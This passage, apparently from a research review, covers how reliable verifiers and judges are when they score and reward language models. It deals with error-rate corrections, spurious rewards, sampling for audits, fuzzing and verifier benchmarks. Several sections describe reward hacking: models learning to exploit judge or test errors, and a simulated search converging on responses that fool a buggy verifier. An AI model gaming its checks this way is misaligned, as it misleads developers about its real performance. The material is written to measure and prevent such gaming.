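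Judges can also fail less dramatically. Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each result comes from a single run, and each judge scored only programs from the model it was training, so the comparison can't establish which property of the judge caused the difference.

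### Correcting for known error rates

If t and f are known, an algorithm can apply the accuracy correction from the section on reported scores to each single reward. The corrected reward

(r − f)/(t − f)

averages exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. With t = 90% and f = 20%, an acceptance counts as 1.14 and a rejection as −0.29. With t = 55% and f = 45%, they count as 5.5 and −4.5, so the average is still right but each reward is extremely noisy.

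The algorithm has to apply the correction after calculating advantages. Applying it earlier has no effect, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes both when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues developed such a correction and a second one, the forward correction, which requires only the false-negative rate. They estimated that rate during training by sending about 10% of the matcher's rejections to a small language model. When the matcher's false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the errors of real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

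Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data in which half of the reference answers were wrong. It did no better than plain GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. Four other modified algorithms did not help consistently either, and all of them remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. On the uncorrected BIRD tasks, the forward correction left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

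Correcting for the average error rate fails when some references are wrong, because the average doesn't describe individual problems. If half of the references are wrong, a matcher accepts about half of the correct responses overall, but it accepts nearly all of them on problems with correct references and none on the rest. A correction based on the average can strengthen or weaken the training signal, but it can't reverse the signal only on the problems with wrong references. Those references have to be found and replaced. Nobody has tested these corrections against errors that a model can learn to exploit, where the false positive rate f can rise from a few per cent to nearly 100% during training.

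### When random rewards improve a model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under the J analysis, a model should learn nothing from random rewards. The gains were much smaller or absent in Llama and OLMo models, some of which got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

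- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of each token, a step known as clipping. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours habits the model already has, even if the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles code, which happens to work well on these problems.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test in its training data and only need a push to recall the answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
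- **Model strength.** A third group calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family as well. They attribute the gains to how capable the model already is.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a version of the third explanation. It reports that random rewards helped both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on some logic tasks that suited them, but did not help Llama on mathematics or either model on harder logic. Contamination of a mathematics benchmark can't account for gains on logic tasks. However, this finding describes when random rewards help, not how. More than one explanation can also be true, since a model may remember some answers and have useful habits that training makes more frequent.

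Zhu and Kang also criticise the work of Shao and colleagues, but their results don't settle the dispute. They re-checked a different experiment, in which the rewards came from reference answers that were supposed to be wrong, though some were right. They also tried random numbers as reference answers, which lowered the model's accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points from its starting level. This differs from a random reward, because a matcher with a random number as its reference rejects almost every correct response.

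Given this dispute, a higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the verifier's rewards were accurate. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, but this was only 7.7 points more than random rewards achieved, and only that difference can be credited to the verifier. A fair test therefore includes a run with random rewards, a run that rewards only the format, a benchmark newer than the model, and at least one model from another family. The last condition is rarely met. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

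## How reliable a verifier must be, and how to measure it

A common summary of a verifier is its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. Accuracy treats both kinds of error alike and depends on the mix of responses in the test. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and no wrong ones, while a lenient one accepts every correct response and 10% of wrong ones. On equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, both have an accuracy of 95%, but they behave very differently in use:

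| Use | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score of a model with 90% true accuracy | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| Reported score of a model with 5% true accuracy | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Precision on problems the model solves 5% of the time | 100% | 34.5% |

The lenient verifier grades the strong model better, and the strict one is better for everything else in the table. A program that rejected every response would also be 95% accurate on the problems in the last row.

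### The error rate each use allows

Suppose a developer wants at least a share π of the accepted responses to be correct. Solving the precision formula for f gives

f ≤ t · p/(1 − p) · (1 − π)/π

Suppose a model solves certain problems 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct response (t = 1). For 95% of the accepted responses to be correct, the fraction of incorrect responses the verifier accepts, f, must be at most (0.05/0.95) × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.28%. If the verifier accepts only half of the correct responses, this limit halves to 0.14%.

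To show that f is this low, the developer can test the verifier on responses known to be wrong. If it accepts none of n such responses, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for f is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30 in which no harmful event occurred.

| Solve rate | Highest f for 95% precision | Wrong responses needed, none accepted | Responses to generate |
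|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28% | about 1,080 | about 1,140 |
| 20% | 1.3% | 228 | 285 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 57 | 114 |

The limit on a verifier's false positive rate for the hard problems is one nineteenth of the limit for problems solved half the time, so showing that a verifier meets it takes 19 times as many wrong responses. A good verifier can also fail the test by chance. If its true f is 0.1%, well under the limit for hard problems, it will accept at least one of 1,080 wrong responses about two times in three. If it accepts one, the sample has to grow to about 1,710 to support the same conclusion.

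The acceptable error rate is different for other uses. In grading, an f of 5% adds 4.75 points to the score of a model that solves 5% of the problems, which nearly doubles it. The same f adds only half a point to the score of a model that solves 90%. In a comparison, even large error rates do little harm to the ranking if they are the same for both methods. In training, no single rate is safe, because the harm depends mostly on whether the model can learn to exploit the error.

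### Conditions for relying on a verdict

A verifier's error rates have to be low on outputs of the model under test. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, judging mathematics without a reference, had a false positive rate of 32% on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% on those by Qwen3-32B.

The verifier's errors must not favour one of the methods being compared, because the difference in scores would then partly reflect a difference in grading. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in t − f between the two models with a confidence interval. The report should also state whether the interval accounts for variation from the choice of labelled responses, the choice of test problems, repeated runs of the judge, or a combination.

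The grader has to be independent of any verifier that selected the responses, or it will repeat that verifier's mistakes.

A verifier should return a verdict on nearly all inputs, because a missing verdict still has to be scored somehow. Zhou and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as half an acceptance. Missing verdicts can be common. When *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited judges to 8 tokens (short pieces of text), several models that reason before answering returned no valid verdict at all. With about 4,000 tokens and the full response to read, one of them, Qwen3-14B, was right 91.1% of the time.

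The verifier's error rates also have to stay low while a model is trained against it. Rates measured before training describe responses the model may no longer write, so developers need to measure them again on the model's outputs at the end of training.

### Labelling a sample of the verdicts

The most direct way to measure errors is to have people judge a sample of responses. If the verifier rejects most responses, a simple random sample contains few accepted ones, so it is better to sample accepted and rejected responses separately. Suppose a verifier has judged 10,000 responses, and people label 100 from each group:

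| Verdict | Responses | Labelled | Verifier errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| Reject | 9,000 | 100 | 3 | 270 |

The verifier was right on 195 of the 200 labelled responses. But when we scale the labels up to the full groups, we estimate that it accepted 980 of about 1,250 correct responses, so t is only 78%. It accepted about 20 of 8,750 wrong ones, so f is 0.23%. The estimate of t is very uncertain (roughly 56% to 95%) because the estimated 270 correct responses that the verifier rejected are extrapolated from only three labels. More of the labelling effort should therefore go to the rejected group.

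Sampling by verdict also makes it easier to show that precision is high. If 60 accepted responses are all correct, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 95% on precision. On problems with a 5% solve rate, the developer must generate about 1,140 responses to get 60 acceptances, but people need to read only those 60. The bound holds only for that mix of problems, whereas an estimate of f can also apply to an easier or harder set if the verifier's error rates don't change with difficulty.

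Zouak and colleagues first planned to test the code of their counterexample checkers, but dropped the plan because judging the code was slow and subjective. Instead, they audited samples of outputs chosen by the checkers' verdicts. Of 101 accepted outputs, 2 were wrong, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is about 0.2% to 7%. Even this careful audit therefore doesn't quite establish a precision of 95%.

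### Using a stronger checker

A stronger checker that was not used in selection or training can label far more responses than people can. For code, this checker may be a larger test suite, and running the tests on the gold patch can also reveal wrong rejections. Certified rewrites can test answer matchers without labels.

Such an audit can also show which test suites to repair. In all three of Zhang's model families, samples from before training predicted which MBPP tasks would later reward wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of these false positives.

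The stronger checker can also make errors. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used three frontier models as reference judges on medical, legal and financial questions, where a judge decides which of the listed criteria a response meets. Two experts reviewed 50 verdicts by one of these judges, Claude Opus 4.6, and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as 6%, so a cheaper judge that disagrees with it on 5% of verdicts is not necessarily worse.

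### Probing a verifier before training

Testing a verifier on ordinary responses may not expose the weaknesses that a model would find in training. Software testers look for such faults by fuzzing, or running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls (structured messages in which a model asks a program to do something).

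Ray generated responses from templates, each with a known label. Some arithmetic responses mention the right number but then give a different final answer, and some programs print the expected result instead of returning it. Two verifiers judge each response, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules. A response that only the first verifier accepts points to a bug. The table gives averages over ten runs.

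| Task | Wrong responses per run | Accepted by the buggy verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs and wrote the strict rules to catch them, so the contrast in the last two columns is expected. The effect of each repair is more useful to know. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer reduced false positives from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and then a tighter numeric tolerance removed the remaining false positives. For tool calls, checking the values in the message as well as its format produced the largest reduction.

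Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct arithmetic responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten stated the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, which is wrong under Ray's rules. A developer with looser rules might accept them. A checker based on SymPy made no errors on the same responses, but it could parse only 76% of all inputs, while Math-Verify could parse 90%. A validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong messages, but only because it could not parse any of them.

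Ray simulated training with a simple learning algorithm that chose among response templates according to their reward. With the buggy arithmetic verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of the chosen responses. Ray did not train a language model, so the experiment shows that rewards can lead a search to these bugs, but not how often a real model would find them.

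The experiments ran on an ordinary computer without a GPU, so fuzzing is practical even for a small team. The percentages from fuzzing can't go into the precision formula, because they depend on which templates the tester chose. Estimating how often the errors occur still requires a labelled sample.

### What benchmarks of verifiers measure

Two benchmarks are called *VerifyBench*. Both use labels from human annotators to test whether a verifier can compare a response with a reference answer. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) covers mathematics, logic and general reasoning, with equal numbers of numeric, algebraic, multiple-choice and text answers. It also includes a hard set of responses on which five strong language models split three to two. The one by Li and colleagues has expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

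| | Yan, standard set | Yan, hard set | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,989 |
| Share that are correct | 50% | 29% | 45% |
| Models that wrote them | 22 | 18 | 1 (QwQ-32B) |

The mix of responses in a test set strongly affects verifiers' scores. On Yan and colleagues' standard set, Math-Verify is right 67.0% of the time and GPT-4o 93.2%. On their hard set, Math-Verify rises to 76.0% and GPT-4o falls to 72.6%. A program that rejects everything would score 70.9% on the hard set, so that set favours a matcher that errs mainly by rejecting correct answers. It also disadvantages the five models used to select it, because it contains only responses that at least two of them misjudged.

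A verifier can also have fairly high accuracy and still reject many correct responses. On Li and colleagues' mathematics questions, four versions of xVerify have accuracies of about 80% but accept only 54% to 65% of the correct responses (their recall). The recall figures for the smallest and largest versions are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so one table probably has mislabelled rows, but this doesn't affect the range.

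A verifier's benchmark score only roughly predicts how useful it is as a reward. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several verifiers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges that scored 81% or less on the standard set left the model worse than before training, while those that scored 92% or more improved it. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a closer relationship. Its benchmark has 2,530 responses to science and engineering problems and requires verifiers to check the derivation as well as the answer. Verifier accuracy on this benchmark predicted training results with an R² above 0.92.

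Other comparisons found a weaker link between a verifier's accuracy and training results. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved training results by only 0.8 points. Plesner and colleagues compared up to 12 judges as rewards and measured their agreement with the reference judges by F1, which combines precision and recall. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, while the Qwen model that used itself as the judge ended below its starting score.

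These findings are compatible if benchmarks can identify poor verifiers but can't reliably rank good ones. The correlation can be strong across a wide range of verifiers even when a benchmark puts those with similar scores in the wrong order. The tasks also differ, and lists of criteria leave more room for interpretation than reference answers do.

Price was not a reliable guide either. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost an estimated $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across all tasks, models trained with Gemma scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge in each setting. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the training results, and they did not train with Opus because grading would have cost too much. A team with a new task should use benchmarks and price to make a shortlist, then use a separate grader to compare the candidates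 in short training runs.

### What to report, and what it costs

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training studies. Four of its items are useful for almost any study that relies on a verifier:

- the verifier's name, version and configuration, including how it extracts answers
- the false positive and false negative rates, with intervals, on the tested model's own outputs
- the share of inputs on which the verifier returned a verdict
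- the grader behind the final scores, listed separately from the verifier used for selection or training

Three of these take minutes to record. Xin also recommends naming the runtime (the software that runs the parser), because the same matcher can behave differently under another version of it.

Measuring a verifier's error rates takes work, but it is manageable in a small study. Suppose a study compares two prompts on 500 problems, and a matcher accepts 400 of the 500 responses for each prompt. Reading all 200 rejected responses finds every wrong rejection, and reading 60 accepted ones per prompt gives a rough check for wrong acceptances. At a minute each, these 320 responses take between five and six hours.

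This is worth doing if the claimed improvement is a few points, since a change in answer format alone can make that much difference. For a 20-point gain on problems with short numerical answers, a sample of the rejections is probably enough. For a 2-point gain, 60 accepted responses per prompt are too few, because even if all 60 are correct, as many as 5% of the 400 could be wrong, which is 4 points of accuracy. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 240 per prompt, and grading every response by hand may then be simpler.

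The full protocol for training studies also includes error rates at the start and end of training, several random seeds, and the comparison runs recommended at the end of the previous section. These extra runs can multiply the compute bill, so a small team may have to limit its claims to the one model it trained. It can still publish the responses and verdicts at almost no cost, so others can regrade the responses with a better verifier.
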